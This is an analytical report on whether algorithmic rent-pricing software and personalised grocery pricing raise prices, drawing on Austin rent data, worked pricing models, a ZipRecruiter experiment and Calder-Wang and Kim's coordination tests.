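The evidence that building lowers rents is good. Pew's *New Housing Slows Rent Growth Most for Older, More Affordable Units* (2025) looked at eleven large metropolitan areas that had increased their housing by at least 10 percent from 2017 to 2023. The combined average rent in their large apartment buildings fell from 2023 to 2024. Britschgi adds that Dallas and Phoenix have much lower rents than San Francisco or Los Angeles despite having many more apartments with RealPage software, and attributes the lower rents to the number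 of homes they have.

Austin is the favourite example of this view's defenders. The city added 120,000 homes between 2015 and 2024, an increase of 30 percent, according to Pew's *Austin’s Surge of New Housing Construction Drove Down Rents* (2026). Its median rent fell from $1,546 in December 2021 to $1,296 in January 2026, while the national median barely moved. From 2023 to 2024, rents in large buildings fell 7 percent overall, 11.4 percent in older, cheaper ones and 2.6 percent in newer, expensive ones. This makes sense if tenants who can afford new buildings move into them, leaving landlords of older buildings to compete for the remaining tenants.

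Austin also has a lot of rent software. Washington Post reporters counted apartments whose landlords may have used it, and Austin had the highest share of the metropolitan areas they compared, about 46 percent, according to KUT (2025), the city's public radio station. Walter, writing for the landlords' council in *Media Coverage of Pricing Software in Rental Housing Misleads the Public*, argues that this contradicts the idea that heavy use of the software means higher rents, though she also says the Post's method has flaws. The count includes every apartment of a company that may have used the software, so it could well be too high. The White House analysis, which counted differently, put Atlanta first, with nearly 70 percent, according to Axios (2024).

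Austin's falling rents rule out the simplest version of the cartel argument, that shared software keeps rents rising whatever happens, but they don't show that the software made rents fall faster. AOBA attributes the decreases mainly to new supply, and KEDT's experts also mention that fewer people were moving to the city. Rents had risen nearly 93 percent from 2010 to 2019, while large landlords across the country were adopting the software. Measuring the software's effect would require comparing Austin with a similar city that built as much housing but used the software less.

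Austin is also a poor place to look for harm, because landlords with many empty apartments have strong reasons to undercut each other and to ignore a recommendation that would stop them. About 14 percent of Austin's apartments were vacant in late 2025, according to HUD, the federal housing department, which uses figures from the data company CoStar. Apartment List's *February 2026 Rental Market Recap* (2026) put Austin's vacancy rate lower, near 10 percent, but San Francisco's at under 4 percent. If shared software raises rents anywhere, it should do so more easily in a city like San Francisco.

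Some defenders of the software misuse comparisons with cities that banned it. Cities tend to ban rent-setting algorithms because their rents are already a problem, so large rent increases in those cities do not show that the bans caused them. *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, cites one-year rent increases of 7.3 percent in New York and 16.9 percent in San Francisco, which both have bans. Sen (2026), in *Austin’s Emerging Momentum is Driven by What Isn’t Being Built*, attributes San Francisco's boom to the AI industry and a lack of new homes.

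Sen also thinks that falling rents in Austin led builders to stop building, and that the effects are starting to appear. Kaufman (2026), in *Apartment Openings Are Falling Fastest in the South*, reports that new openings there are down 60 percent this year. If rents in Austin start to rise, the city will become a better test of the defenders' argument, which predicts that its landlords who use software will raise rents faster than managers without it.

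### Marking down food before it spoils

The case for flexible prices is stronger in supermarkets than in housing, because unsold chicken has to be thrown away, while an unsold apartment can be let next month. Suppose a shop has 20 packs of chicken left that expire tonight, and at a price of p dollars it can sell 24 − 3p of them. At the usual $6 it sells six packs, takes in $36 and throws away fourteen. At $4 it sells twelve, takes in $48 and throws away eight. The shop has already paid its supplier, so the cost of the chicken no longer affects the best price, which is lower than it was in the morning.

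If replacing the paper tags costs more than the $12 the shop would gain, the shop keeps the old price and wastes the unsold food. Economists call this a menu cost, after the cost to a restaurant of printing new menus, and electronic shelf labels remove most of it. Some food would still be wasted, because cutting the price to $2 would sell eighteen packs but bring in only $36 again, so a shop seeking profit would stop at $4.

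In *Digital shelf labels help retailers and don't hurt customers*, Stamatopoulos summarizes his own research at the University of Texas at Austin. He and his co-authors found that British stores used the labels to mark down surplus stock, not to raise prices temporarily. Work with European data found that combining the labels with better stock tracking could almost eliminate food waste. An ordinary barcode identifies the product but not its expiry date, so the shop's computer may not know which packs are about to spoil. A study with Chinese data found that flexible prices also reduce rushed orders and overtime at suppliers, because a shop that can sell off a surplus doesn't need to change its orders so abruptly.

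These savings are real, but shoppers may not pay less on average. A shop that can't easily cut prices in the evening may charge less all day to avoid being left with stock. Once it can cut them, it has less reason to keep morning prices low, like the landlord who no longer keeps rents low to fill the building. Shoppers who can come late then get the bargains, while parents who shop on the way home from school may pay more than before.

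Stamatopoulos doubts that supermarkets will use the labels for surge pricing. He says grocers set prices to keep customers coming back, so a shop that charged more for water before a storm would lose more later than it gained that day. He adds that real-time pricing is hard to do well because customers' responses to price changes are notoriously difficult to measure. The first argument is weakest where customers have only one shop within reach. The second may not last, because price tests and better data make those responses easier to measure.

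## The view that software charges each household what it will bear

The tests and data that show how shoppers as a whole react to a price can also show how individual shoppers react. Critics of personalised (or "surveillance") pricing expect stores to use this to find customers who can't easily shop elsewhere and charge them more.

Lindsay Owens, who heads Groundwork Collaborative, made this case to a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dr. Lindsay Owens, Ph.D*. Owens (2026) argues that for most of the twentieth century, American companies set prices by adding a margin to their costs, but that many now start from what they can persuade each customer to pay. Shoppers used to protect themselves by comparing prices, Owens says, but online they can't tell when a neighbour is getting a better offer.

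A seller also needs some market power, as Hepner (2026) concedes in *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner*, given on behalf of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration. If a customer can easily buy the same thing elsewhere for less, the store loses the sale. Hepner's example of a customer who can't easily do this is someone already at the store. Seven California district attorneys alleged in 2022 that Target's app raised some prices, sometimes by $100, when a shopper came close to a Target store. Target settled before a court ruled on the claim.

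"Groceries are a necessity, not a luxury," the grocery workers' union UFCW (2026) told a Senate hearing on surveillance pricing. Economics partly supports this distinction, because people who think a television is overpriced can wait a year to buy one, while food shoppers can only protect themselves by going to another store.

### Shoppers with and without cars

Suppose a store buys an item for $2. At a price of p dollars, shoppers with cars buy 100 − 20p units and shoppers without cars buy 100 − 10p. Shoppers with cars react more strongly to price because they can drive to another store.

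If the store must charge everybody the same price, it sells 200 − 30p items and its profit is (p − 2) × (200 − 30p). Setting the derivative to zero gives 260 − 60p = 0, so the most profitable price is about $4.33. The store could charge more than $5 and lose the shoppers with cars, but it would then earn at most $160, slightly less than the $163 it earns at $4.33.

A store that can tell the two groups apart solves the problem twice:

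with a car: (p − 2) × (100 − 20p) is highest when 140 − 40p = 0, so p = $3.50

without a car: (p − 2) × (100 − 10p) is highest when 120 − 20p = 0, so p = $6.00

| | One price | Separate prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price with a car | $4.33 | $3.50 |
| Price without a car | $4.33 | $6.00 |
| Items bought with a car | 13.3 | 30 |
| Items bought without a car | 56.7 | 40 |
| Total sold | 70 | 70 |
| Average price paid | $4.33 | $4.93 |
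| Store's profit | $163 | $205 |

The average price paid is (30 × $3.50 + 40 × $6.00) / 70, or about $4.93, an increase of nearly 14 percent. The total sold stays at 70 because, when demand follows a straight line, the most profitable price sells half of what the store would sell at cost. At the $2 cost, the two groups would buy 60 and 80 items, so the store sells half of 140, or 70, whether it sets one price or two. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, credit this result to Arthur Pigou, who published it in 1920.

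The store pays its supplier $140 either way, so the extra $42 that shoppers spend is all profit. Shoppers as a group lose more than $42 in consumer surplus, which is the most a buyer would have paid for each item minus its price, added up over all purchases. Shoppers with cars gain about $18 and shoppers without cars lose about $81, partly because those without cars go without almost 17 items they would have bought at $4.33.

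Hepner calls a single price a shield for this reason. With a single price, the store can't charge shoppers without cars $6 unless it is willing to lose the others, so people who shop around keep prices down for people who can't.

### When separate prices help shoppers

The result reverses if the example has households on tight budgets instead of shoppers with cars. These households buy 100 − 25p items, so they buy nothing above $4. If the store must set a single price, it charges $6 and sells 40 items to the other group, because a price low enough to attract the households on tight budgets would earn it less, at most $121. With separate prices, the households on tight budgets pay $3 and buy 25 items, while the other group still pays $6. Nobody pays more than under the single price, and the average price paid falls from $6 to $4.85.

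The technology industry's trade association, CCIA, argues that personalised pricing mostly takes this form, with stores giving discounts to customers they might otherwise lose, who are often poorer. The Sling, a site critical of corporate power, replies that a shopper who would pay at most $2.65 for a dozen eggs, and is charged exactly that, is no better off for buying them. This is true if the store knows each shopper's limit. In the example, the store knows only which group a shopper belongs to, and most of the households paying $3 would have paid more.

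How much the store knows about its shoppers therefore matters. Suppose ten shoppers each want one item that costs the store $2. Four would pay up to $3 and six up to $5. If the store charges everyone the same price, it does best at $5, selling six items for a profit of $18. With perfect data, it charges each shopper the most they would pay, sells all ten items and makes a profit of $22, but no shopper is better off.

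Now suppose the data sort shoppers into only two groups. One group has the four who would pay $3 and two of those who would pay $5, and the other has the remaining four. The store earns $6 from the mixed group whether it charges $3 or $5. If it charges that group $3, all ten shoppers get the item, two of them save $2 each, and the store still earns $18 in total. If it charges that group $5, shoppers gain nothing.

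Bergemann and colleagues prove that the gains can be divided in any way between these extremes, depending on what data a single seller has. The seller never earns less than it would with one price, but shoppers may get all of the additional gains or lose all the gains they had under one price. Theory alone therefore can't show whether personalised pricing by a single store harms shoppers. A grocer that collects its own data has no reason to prefer grouping shoppers in the way that helps them.

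### Two stores that both personalise

The argument changes when sellers compete. In *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, Thisse and Vives (1988) studied two rivals that could each charge everyone the same price or set prices by customer location. Both choose to price by location, although both might earn more if neither did.

In a simple model, a one-mile street has a store at each end. Shoppers live evenly spread along it, each buys one item, and travelling a mile costs them $1. The item costs the stores $2. If each store charges everyone the same price, both charge $3. If both know where everyone lives and price individually, the far store will offer any shopper a price as low as $2 to win the sale. A shopper a quarter of a mile from the near store would travel an extra half mile to the far one, which costs 50 cents, so the near store can charge that shopper no more than $2.50.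 Only people living next door to a store still pay $3, and the average price falls to $2.50.

Shoppers in this model differ only in where they live. Suppose instead that half of them have no car, and that a mile costs those shoppers $4 in time, fares and effort. The single price is then $3.60. With personalised prices, shoppers with cars pay $2.50 on average and shoppers without cars pay $4.00. The overall average drops to $3.25, so competition does lower the bill, as the economists say, but people who can't shop around pay more, as the critics say.

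The average price may not fall either. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) shows that Thisse and Vives's result depends on nearly everyone buying from somebody. When a product is expensive to supply, some people go without, and others value only one seller's product at more than it costs to supply, so that seller can charge them their maximum. When costs rise, stores that personalise prices also pass the full increase on to shoppers with a good alternative, while stores with a single price absorb some of it. In Rhodes and Zhou's simulations, personalised pricing can leave shoppers as a whole worse off even when a moderately large number of firms compete.

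### A field experiment on employers

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) tested personalised prices with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job applicants. In 2015 the company showed each of 7,867 prospective customers, most of them small firms, one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399, instead of its usual $99. Dubé and Misra then estimated how strongly each firm would react to price from what it had entered on the registration form, such as its state, the type of job and the benefits it offered.

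The most profitable single price was an estimated $327. Personalised prices ran from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. Compared with charging everyone $327, personalised pricing raised expected profit by 19 percent and reduced consumer surplus by 25 percent, even though 63 percent of customers would have paid less. The customers who gained tended to be smaller firms that offered fewer benefits, which fits the argument that discounts go to those with less money.

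ZipRecruiter then tried the prices on about 5,300 new customers, but capped them at $499. It earned $22.57 per prospective customer at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalised prices. The gain from $249 to personalised prices is less certain than the others (p = 0.069). With the cap, the estimated loss of consumer surplus shrinks to 2 percent compared with the $327 price, and is about 11 percent compared with the $249 the company actually charged.

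Customers lost far more when ZipRecruiter discovered that it could charge more than $99. Doubling the price to $199 had reduced sign-ups by only a quarter, and soon after the first experiment the company raised its standard price to $249. A price test can therefore lead a company to charge everyone more.

ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses buying a subscription, not households buying necessities. An additional subscriber costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, and its managers expected no response from competitors. Supermarkets pay for every carton and have watched their rivals' prices for decades, so they are less likely to be charging only a third of the most profitable price. But they also have better data. Dubé and Misra cite earlier research that found purchase histories much more useful for personalising prices than facts such as age or income, and a grocer with a loyalty programme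 may have years of purchase records.

### Whether food shoppers can go elsewhere

According to Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Personalised Pricing* (2021), a seller can charge people different prices only if it can tell customers apart, has enough market power to charge more than marginal cost, and faces no risk that customers who pay less will resell to those who pay more. Loyalty accounts and shopping apps identify customers, and few people would resell a carton of milk, so most of the uncertainty for food is about market power, which depends on how many stores a household can reach.

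Because everyone eats, the food market as a whole resembles the one in which Rhodes and Zhou expect competing stores to undercut each other. A household with only one shop in reach doesn't benefit from this competition, and the shop can treat it much as the store in the first example treated shoppers without cars. Home delivery could give the household another choice if a second company delivers there for a low fee.

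Staples, an American office supplier, charged online customers less if they were within about 20 miles of a rival's shop. Poorer people tended to live further from its competitors, so they paid more on average, apparently without Staples intending it.

CCIA's claim that price-sensitive shoppers are often poorer also has weak support. Biswas, Yoganarasimhan and Zhang (2026), in *How does online shopping affect offline price sensitivity?*, report that later grocery research found only weak links between price sensitivity and characteristics such as income. Their own study of a Brazilian pet-supplies chain gives some support to the view that shoppers can protect themselves. Customers who started buying online became more sensitive to prices in the chain's physical shops in three of four product categories. Their sensitivity rose by 8 percent for dog food and far more for hygiene products. They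 seem to have learned to wait for promotions, which is harder with fresh food.

*Loyalty Has a Price Tag* (University at Buffalo, 2025) reports a survey of 2,011 American shoppers, most of whom said they would switch retailers for a 20 percent discount. If shoppers need a discount that large to switch, a store could charge some of them several percent more without losing them.

Some stores also have more data on their customers than others. Owens says that Kroger collects data on 63 million customers, which a small independent grocer can't match. Rhodes and Zhou find that shoppers can be worse off when only some sellers can personalise prices than when all or none can.

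Stores that personalise food prices usually do so through loyalty programmes. FMI (2026) says that these programmes are voluntary and help customers save money, while Owens calls them a Trojan horse for collecting data. In the example with cars, the store could post a price of $6.00 and send a $2.50 coupon to everyone with a car. Customers would see only a discount, but those with cars would pay $3.50 and the rest $6.00, as in the table. Whether a coupon saves anybody money depends on what the shelf price would have been without it. Hepner would allow loyalty rewards that every member gets on the same terms and advertised discounts for groups such as students, but not individual discounts.

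### What people accept

Most people dislike personalised prices, and describing them as discounts reduces their objections only slightly. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *Does everyone have a price?*, surveyed two representative samples of about 1,200 Dutch adults in 2016. More than 80 percent found it unacceptable and unfair for online shops to charge people different prices for the same product, and 72 percent favoured a ban. When the question described a discount based on online behaviour, about 65 percent still objected, whether the discount went to themselves or to others.

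Yet a supermarket discount for loyalty card holders was the most popular of fifteen pricing practices in the second survey, with 44 percent finding it acceptable and 12 percent unacceptable. Respondents may have assumed that every card holder gets the same discount. More of them rejected than accepted a market vendor charging less to people who look poor, so economists who defend personalised pricing because it helps poorer shoppers can't assume that the public will agree.

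American answers vary more. In Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026), nearly 80 percent of voters called it unfair to set prices with personal data. *Surveillance pricing*, by the commercial pollster Talker Research, found 62 percent concerned about the practice. But the Manchester Times' *Is ‘surveillance pricing’ the next retail nightmare?* reported that in the same survey only 37 percent thought it less fair than fixed prices, while 30 percent thought it fairer. Some of the gap probably comes from how the pollsters explained the practice. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Unveils New Focus Group Research* (2026), focus groups knew little about surveillance pricing until the organizers described it, and then objected at once.

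Public anger can restrain sellers. ZipRecruiter's managers capped their prices partly because they feared losing goodwill if they charged more, and Instacart ended its price tests after investigators exposed them. But shoppers have to notice personalised prices before they can object, and 57 percent of the Dutch respondents said they had never come across one online. Few of them would notice a personalised price if it came as a coupon by email.

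## Whether landlords who use the software charge more than they otherwise would

Large American apartment buildings whose managers use pricing software charge about 27 percent more rent than those whose managers don't. Much of that gap is unrelated to the software, because the buildings that use it are fifteen years newer on average and more of them have a pool or a clubhouse. To measure the software's effect, researchers have to estimate what the same buildings would have charged without it.

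Calder-Wang and Kim, economists at the Wharton School and Boston College, have made the most thorough attempt to measure whether the software raises rents, in a paper they have revised several times since 2023. The February 2026 version compares landlords who use the software with those who don't, and neighbourhoods where many landlords use it with those where few do. It also uses a statistical model of renters' choices to test whether landlords who use the software set rents as competing landlords would.

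### Finding the adopters

RealPage doesn't publish a list of its customers, so Calder-Wang and Kim put one together by hand. They used archived lists from a housing conference that surveyed its participants from 2008 to 2011, press releases in which software companies announced new customers, and web searches. When they found that a management company used the software in a given year, they counted all its buildings as adopters from that year on.

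They matched this list with data from Moody's Analytics, which surveys managers of large market-rate buildings about asking rents and occupancy. The data cover 2005 to 2019. By the end they include 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments in 50 metropolitan areas, or roughly 80 percent of the apartments in those areas' buildings with twenty or more units. By 2019, a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments belonged to adopters.

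Ezrielev (2025), in *Is There an Economic Justification for the Attacks on Rent Algorithms?*, objects that Calder-Wang and Kim had no basis for assuming that a company uses the software in all its buildings and never stops using it. He is right about the buildings, since ProPublica found Seattle companies that used it in only some of theirs. The assumption that companies keep using it is safer, because RealPage reported that about 96.5 percent of its customers renewed in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim's total of 2.42 million adopters' apartments in the 50 areas is also about right, since RealPage's disclosures imply 2.55 million, but it could still include the wrong buildings.

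The data record only the company that managed each building in 2019. If Greystar, the largest management company, took over a building in 2017, Calder-Wang and Kim would treat that building as an adopter from 2010, when Greystar started using the software. They argue that such errors mix non-adopters in with the adopters, which makes the measured difference too small. This is true if the errors are random. If large companies preferred to take over buildings in neighbourhoods where rents were rising, the errors would make the software's effect on rents look larger than it was.

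### Telling quick pricing from coordination

If the software only follows demand, buildings that use it should have lower rents and fewer empty apartments than neighbouring buildings in a recession, because other landlords are slow to cut rents. In a boom, they should have higher rents and more empty apartments. If the software coordinates rents, buildings that use it should have more empty apartments and rents at least as high as their neighbours' in both booms and recessions. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two effects only with data from a recession.

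Another test is how rents change with the number of landlords in a neighbourhood who use the software. Suppose the landlords of the two buildings in the earlier examples have both kept their rents at $1,600 to stay full. One installs a program that finds the most profitable rent. The rent rises to $1,680, and the landlord lets 88 apartments instead of 96. Then the other landlord installs the same program. If the program maximizes each landlord's profit separately, both rents settle at $1,684 and each landlord lets 88.4 apartments. If it maximizes their joint profit, both charge $1,733 and let 84 apartments each.

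When a second landlord starts using the software, rent and occupancy in the first landlord's building both rise slightly if the two are competing, but rent rises a lot and occupancy falls if they are coordinating.

| | Software follows demand | Software coordinates rents |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters compared with others in a recession | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Equal or higher rents, emptier buildings |
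| Adopters compared with others in a boom | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Equal or higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Adopters as penetration rises | Rents and occupancy move together | Rents rise, occupancy falls |

### Adopters in the recession and the recovery

Calder-Wang and Kim divide the buildings in each metropolitan area into four groups by rent. They measure how a building's rent changed after its manager adopted the software, and subtract the change over the same years at buildings in the same group whose managers never adopted it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of permanent advantages, such as a good location, and of anything that affected the whole group, such as a local boom in luxury apartments. It assumes that without the software, adopters' rents would have changed by the same amount as the others'. Nobody can check that directly,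 but in the five years before adoption, adopters' rents and occupancy showed no sign of diverging from those at the other buildings.

Companies might still have adopted the software just when they expected their buildings to do well. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore use an instrument, a variable that affects whether a building gets the software but should have no other connection with its rent. Their instrument is the share of other companies' buildings that use the software in the other cities where the building's manager operates, and it predicts adoption well. Management companies usually choose software for the whole company. A company that operates in Seattle, where many other companies use the software, is more likely to adopt it, and its buildings in Dallas then get it for reasons unrelated to Dallas.

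The table compares adopters' rents and occupancy with those of similar buildings without the software. A dagger marks differences that are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Year | Rent, main method | Occupancy (points), main method | Rent, with instrument | Occupancy (points), with instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −0.9% | +0.3 | −2.0% | −1.7 |
| 2009 | −3.7%† | +0.4 | −15.9%† | −0.5 |
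| 2010 | −0.7% | −0.2 | −7.0%† | −0.7 |
| 2012 | +0.7% | −0.5† | −2.3%† | −1.1† |
| 2015 | +2.7%† | −0.7† | +3.7%† | −1.0† |
| 2018 | +2.0%† | −0.5 | +4.4%† | −0.4 |

In 2009, the worst year for landlords, those who used the software charged less than those who didn't under each of Calder-Wang and Kim's methods. This is strong evidence against the idea that the software kept rents up regardless of market conditions. The size of the difference is uncertain, since the main method gives a range of 0.5 to 7 percent.

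The evidence that these cuts filled apartments is weak. The estimated gain in occupancy in 2009 is well within the margin of error, and only an older version of the method finds a significant gain, of 0.3 points. With the instrument, adopters' buildings had lower rents but also slightly more empty apartments, which could happen if the recession hit their buildings harder than others in the same group. Calder-Wang and Kim also find that adopters cut rents more in cities where unemployment rose more. They take this as evidence that adopters adjust rents quickly, but it could also be because the recession hit adopters' buildings harder.

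Asking rents may be misleading here too, because in a slump some landlords cut the rent while others keep the asking rent and offer a free month. If the software led landlords to cut the rent instead of offering free months, adopters' asking rents would look lower in 2009 even if tenants paid the same everywhere. But the data also include free rent, and adopters' buildings offered slightly more of it on average than others did, so the error is probably not large.

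During the recovery, adopters charged more than similar landlords without the software. The gap reached 2.7 percent in 2015 and was still 2.0 percent in 2018, while adopters' occupancy was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower. With both differences included, an adopter collected roughly 2 percent more rent in 2015. This is at the bottom of the range that RealPage advertises, which makes the rent and occupancy figures more credible.

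Adjusting rents to the market more quickly could account for all of that gap. If rents are rising by 4 percent a year, a manager who lags the market by six to eight months charges 2.0 to 2.7 percent less than the market rent. The gap could also come from landlords who stopped keeping rents low to fill their buildings, or from coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim said at a February 2026 conference that each of these raises rents, but only coordination is likely to concern antitrust authorities. Landlords who adopted the software in 2010 and 2011, as the recovery began, charged more than non-adopters in every later year.

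### Neighbourhoods with many adopters

Calder-Wang and Kim look for coordination by comparing adopters in different census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people. Adoption varies widely even within one city. In Irvine, California, 72 of the 78 buildings in the data belonged to adopters in 2019, while some parts of Cleveland and Memphis had none.

The comparison measures each building against its own average and removes changes shared that year by all buildings in the same city and rent group. It then tests whether an adopter's rent and occupancy changed more in tracts where the share of apartments on the same program grew faster. An earlier version of the paper compared whole markets, which made it harder to rule out that markets with many adopters differed in other ways.

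The table shows what happens to an adopter's building when the share of nearby apartments on the same program rises by ten percentage points. YieldStar is RealPage's original program, and LRO is the rival it bought at the end of 2017. A dagger again marks significant estimates.

| Comparison | Rent, YieldStar | Rent, LRO | Occupancy, YieldStar | Occupancy, LRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census tracts, same city and rent group | +0.4%† | +0.7%† | −0.4 points† | −0.6 points† |
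| Census tracts, same submarket | +0.2% | +0.4%† | −0.3 points† | −0.4 points† |
| ZIP codes, same city and rent group | +0.2% | +0.6%† | −0.1 points | −0.6 points† |

Rents rise and occupancy falls in every row, as we would expect from coordination but not from quick pricing. The pattern is solid for LRO. For YieldStar, the rent increase falls by half and is no longer statistically significant when the comparison is made within one submarket (a part of a city, such as central Dallas) or uses ZIP codes instead of census tracts.

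A neighbourhood that is becoming fashionable would also have rising rents and more new buildings, whose managers often use the software. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that higher demand would fill apartments, whereas adopters' occupancy falls. This answers the simplest version of the objection well, but developers build where rents are rising, and while new buildings are filling up, older ones nearby may have more vacancies. Such a neighbourhood could have higher rents and lower occupancy without coordination.

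The other program, LRO, provides a better check. If construction or rising costs caused the pattern, rents in YieldStar buildings should also rise when more of their neighbours use LRO. In the tract data, a ten-point increase in LRO's share goes with 0.03 percent lower rents in YieldStar buildings, and the same increase in YieldStar's share goes with 0.1 percent higher rents in LRO buildings. Neither effect is significant. A neighbourhood explanation would have to account for why only neighbours with the same program matter. The ZIP code data are less clear. In those data, a larger LRO share goes with lower occupancy in YieldStar buildings, while a larger YieldStar share goes with higher occupancy in LRO buildings, and both effects are significant.

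Ezrielev thinks the result for LRO undermines the study. The Justice Department didn't allege that LRO was illegal, and said it needed less private data from competitors than YieldStar did. If pooled private data caused the higher rents, LRO should show a smaller effect, but its effect is larger. This is evidence against private data as the main cause, but weaker evidence against coordination, because a program can arrive at coordinated rents using public data, as the two-building example showed.

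### What the rents imply about costs

In the comparisons so far, higher property taxes or repair bills could have produced the same pattern even if landlords were competing. Nobody outside the companies sees a landlord's marginal cost, so Calder-Wang and Kim infer it from a model of renter demand.

Calder-Wang and Kim model each household as choosing the apartment with the best combination of rent, bedrooms, building age and overall quality, and use census data to estimate how tastes differ. Richer households are less sensitive to rent, for example, and larger ones want more bedrooms. Attractive apartments are both expensive and popular, so a simple comparison would suggest that renters hardly care about price. To avoid this, they use a measure of how closely each building's rivals resemble it, since a building surrounded by near-copies has to charge less, however good it is. After their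 controls, this measure explains only about 1 percent of the remaining variation in rents, so the whole model depends on a small part of the variation in the data.

The model covers ten metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2019: Atlanta, Charlotte, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Minneapolis, Portland, San Diego, Seattle and Washington, D.C. Calder-Wang and Kim started with the areas with the most apartments, dropped New York because of its rent regulation and several others because they lacked reliable tax records, and added Seattle and Charlotte because of the lawsuits and the software's wide use there. Their results may not hold for cities where few landlords use the software.

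The median building has an elasticity of −3.26, according to the paper's text (its table gives that number as the mean and −3.00 as the median). All the large buildings in an area together have an elasticity of only −1.30. By the formula from the start of this report, a landlord with an elasticity of −3.26 who prices alone should have a markup of 31 percent of the rent, while a single owner of every large building in the area would aim for 77 percent.

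Landlords who actually use the software can achieve only a small part of that increase by coordinating. Of every 100 households that leave one of these buildings, 79 move to a rental outside the data, such as a small building or a rented house, and only 21 move to another large building. In 2016 each program had about one in six or seven of the apartments in large buildings. If each program coordinates only its own customers' rents, those customers can therefore keep perhaps three or four of the 100 departing households, unless their buildings are near each other. This helps explain why Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination has a modest average effect of about $25 a month.

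### Testing for coordination

A building's cost is its rent minus the landlord's markup, but the markup depends on whether landlords compete. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore calculate each building's cost twice, once assuming that landlords using the same program compete and once assuming that they coordinate. They then check which set of costs looks more like real costs.

Suppose, using the two-building numbers, that buildings whose closest rivals use the same program charge $1,733, and similar buildings whose rivals use something else charge $1,684. If all landlords compete, the formulas imply that an extra tenant costs $893 a month in the first group and $800 in the second. If landlords in the first group coordinate, the formulas imply a cost of $800 in both. Using the same program as nearby landlords doesn't make repairs more expensive, so coordination is the better explanation.

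The real test uses the same logic. It relies on measures of how close each building's rivals are, because these should affect what a landlord can charge but not what an apartment costs to run. It also allows costs to differ between buildings and to rise as a building fills up. The result is positive if the data fit coordination better and negative if they fit competition better. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance.

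For 2009 to 2017, the paper's text gives 2.67 for LRO's customers and 2.93 for RealPage's, while its table gives 2.21 and 2.82. Calder-Wang and Kim don't explain the discrepancy, but it doesn't change the conclusion. For all RealPage's customers in 2018 and 2019, after it had bought LRO, the number is 1.48, so the data can't be used to distinguish full coordination from competition. The data for those years do favour limited coordination over none.

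A landlord who owns several buildings would set their rents jointly even without software, and ownership records may not show that the buildings share an owner. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore repeat the test, treating all buildings run by the same management company as having one owner. The test statistics fall to 2.14 and 2.21 but remain significant. They also test whether customers of the two programs coordinated with each other before 2017 and find no significant evidence that they did, although the statistic for slight coordination is 1.92, just under the threshold.

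The test only shows which of two explanations fits the data better, and both could be wrong. Calder-Wang and Kim chose it partly because mistakes in the demand model would distort a direct estimate of how much landlords coordinate even more. But the test doesn't measure the degree of coordination well. For LRO, it can't distinguish full coordination from nearly full coordination, and for both programs it favours even slight coordination over none. The $25 estimate assumes full coordination among customers of the same program, so the effect would be smaller if coordination was partial.

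The demand model also appears unstable. In the 2024 version of the paper, the median building's elasticity was −4.79 and that of all buildings together was −1.93, according to a technical appendix by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, which used both numbers to estimate the harm to renters. The change from −4.79 to −3.26 raises the markup of a landlord who prices alone from 21 to 31 percent of the rent.

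The conclusion about coordination has changed as well. Majidzadeh, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Alleged ‘Algorithmic Collusion’ In Rental Housing*, report that the 2023 version, *Coordinated vs Efficient Prices*, favoured coordination only if landlords without software were assumed to price efficiently, an assumption Calder-Wang and Kim didn't believe. The 2026 version improves the method and avoids this problem by testing only landlords who use the software, since it makes no recommendations to anyone else.

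The model's results for landlords without software are still odd. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that their markups were 49 percent above the most profitable level in 2009–2011, 21 percent below it in 2012–2015 and 29 percent below it in 2016–2019. If managers had only been slow to react, the gap should have been shrinking by 2016–2019, but it grew. At the median elasticity, a markup 29 percent too low means a rent about 9 percent too low, yet the comparison of actual rents found that adopters charged only 2 to 3 percent more than non-adopters. The model covers ten areas and the comparison fifty, but the difference between the two estimates is large enough to suggest that the model overstates how much landlords could charge.

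Some later papers treat the question as settled. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026), for example, describes a well-supported consensus that the software raises rents above competitive levels. But the White House estimate uses elasticities from Calder-Wang and Kim and assumes coordination instead of testing for it, so it isn't independent confirmation.

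### The 2017 merger

RealPage's purchase of LRO looks like an ideal natural experiment because it suddenly made two groups of landlords customers of the same company without changing their buildings. If a shared vendor leads to coordinated rents, rents should have risen most where the two programs had divided the market between them and least where one already dominated.

Calder-Wang and Kim measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of all competitors' squared market shares, which runs from near 0 to 10,000. The Justice Department considers a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. When buildings are grouped by owner, the HHI is below 80 in all ten metropolitan areas. When all buildings that use the same program count as one competitor, it is close to 2,800 in Seattle. Across all 666 submarkets in the data, treating the merged company's customers as one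 competitor raises the number that were highly concentrated in 2019 from 75 to 194.

Neither rents nor occupancy changed significantly in response to the merger. Where the merger was predicted to raise the index by 1,000 points, rents changed by −0.17 percent in the following year, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points either way, which excludes an increase of more than about 0.2 percent. Calder-Wang and Kim found the same when they controlled for local economic conditions and when they looked only at adopters.

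Majidzadeh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, got a similar result with public data. They compared Zillow's rent index in metropolitan areas where the merged company had a large market share with the index in areas where it had a small one, and found no consistent significant effect. They concluded they couldn't rule out that higher rents in RealPage buildings have nothing to do with coordination.

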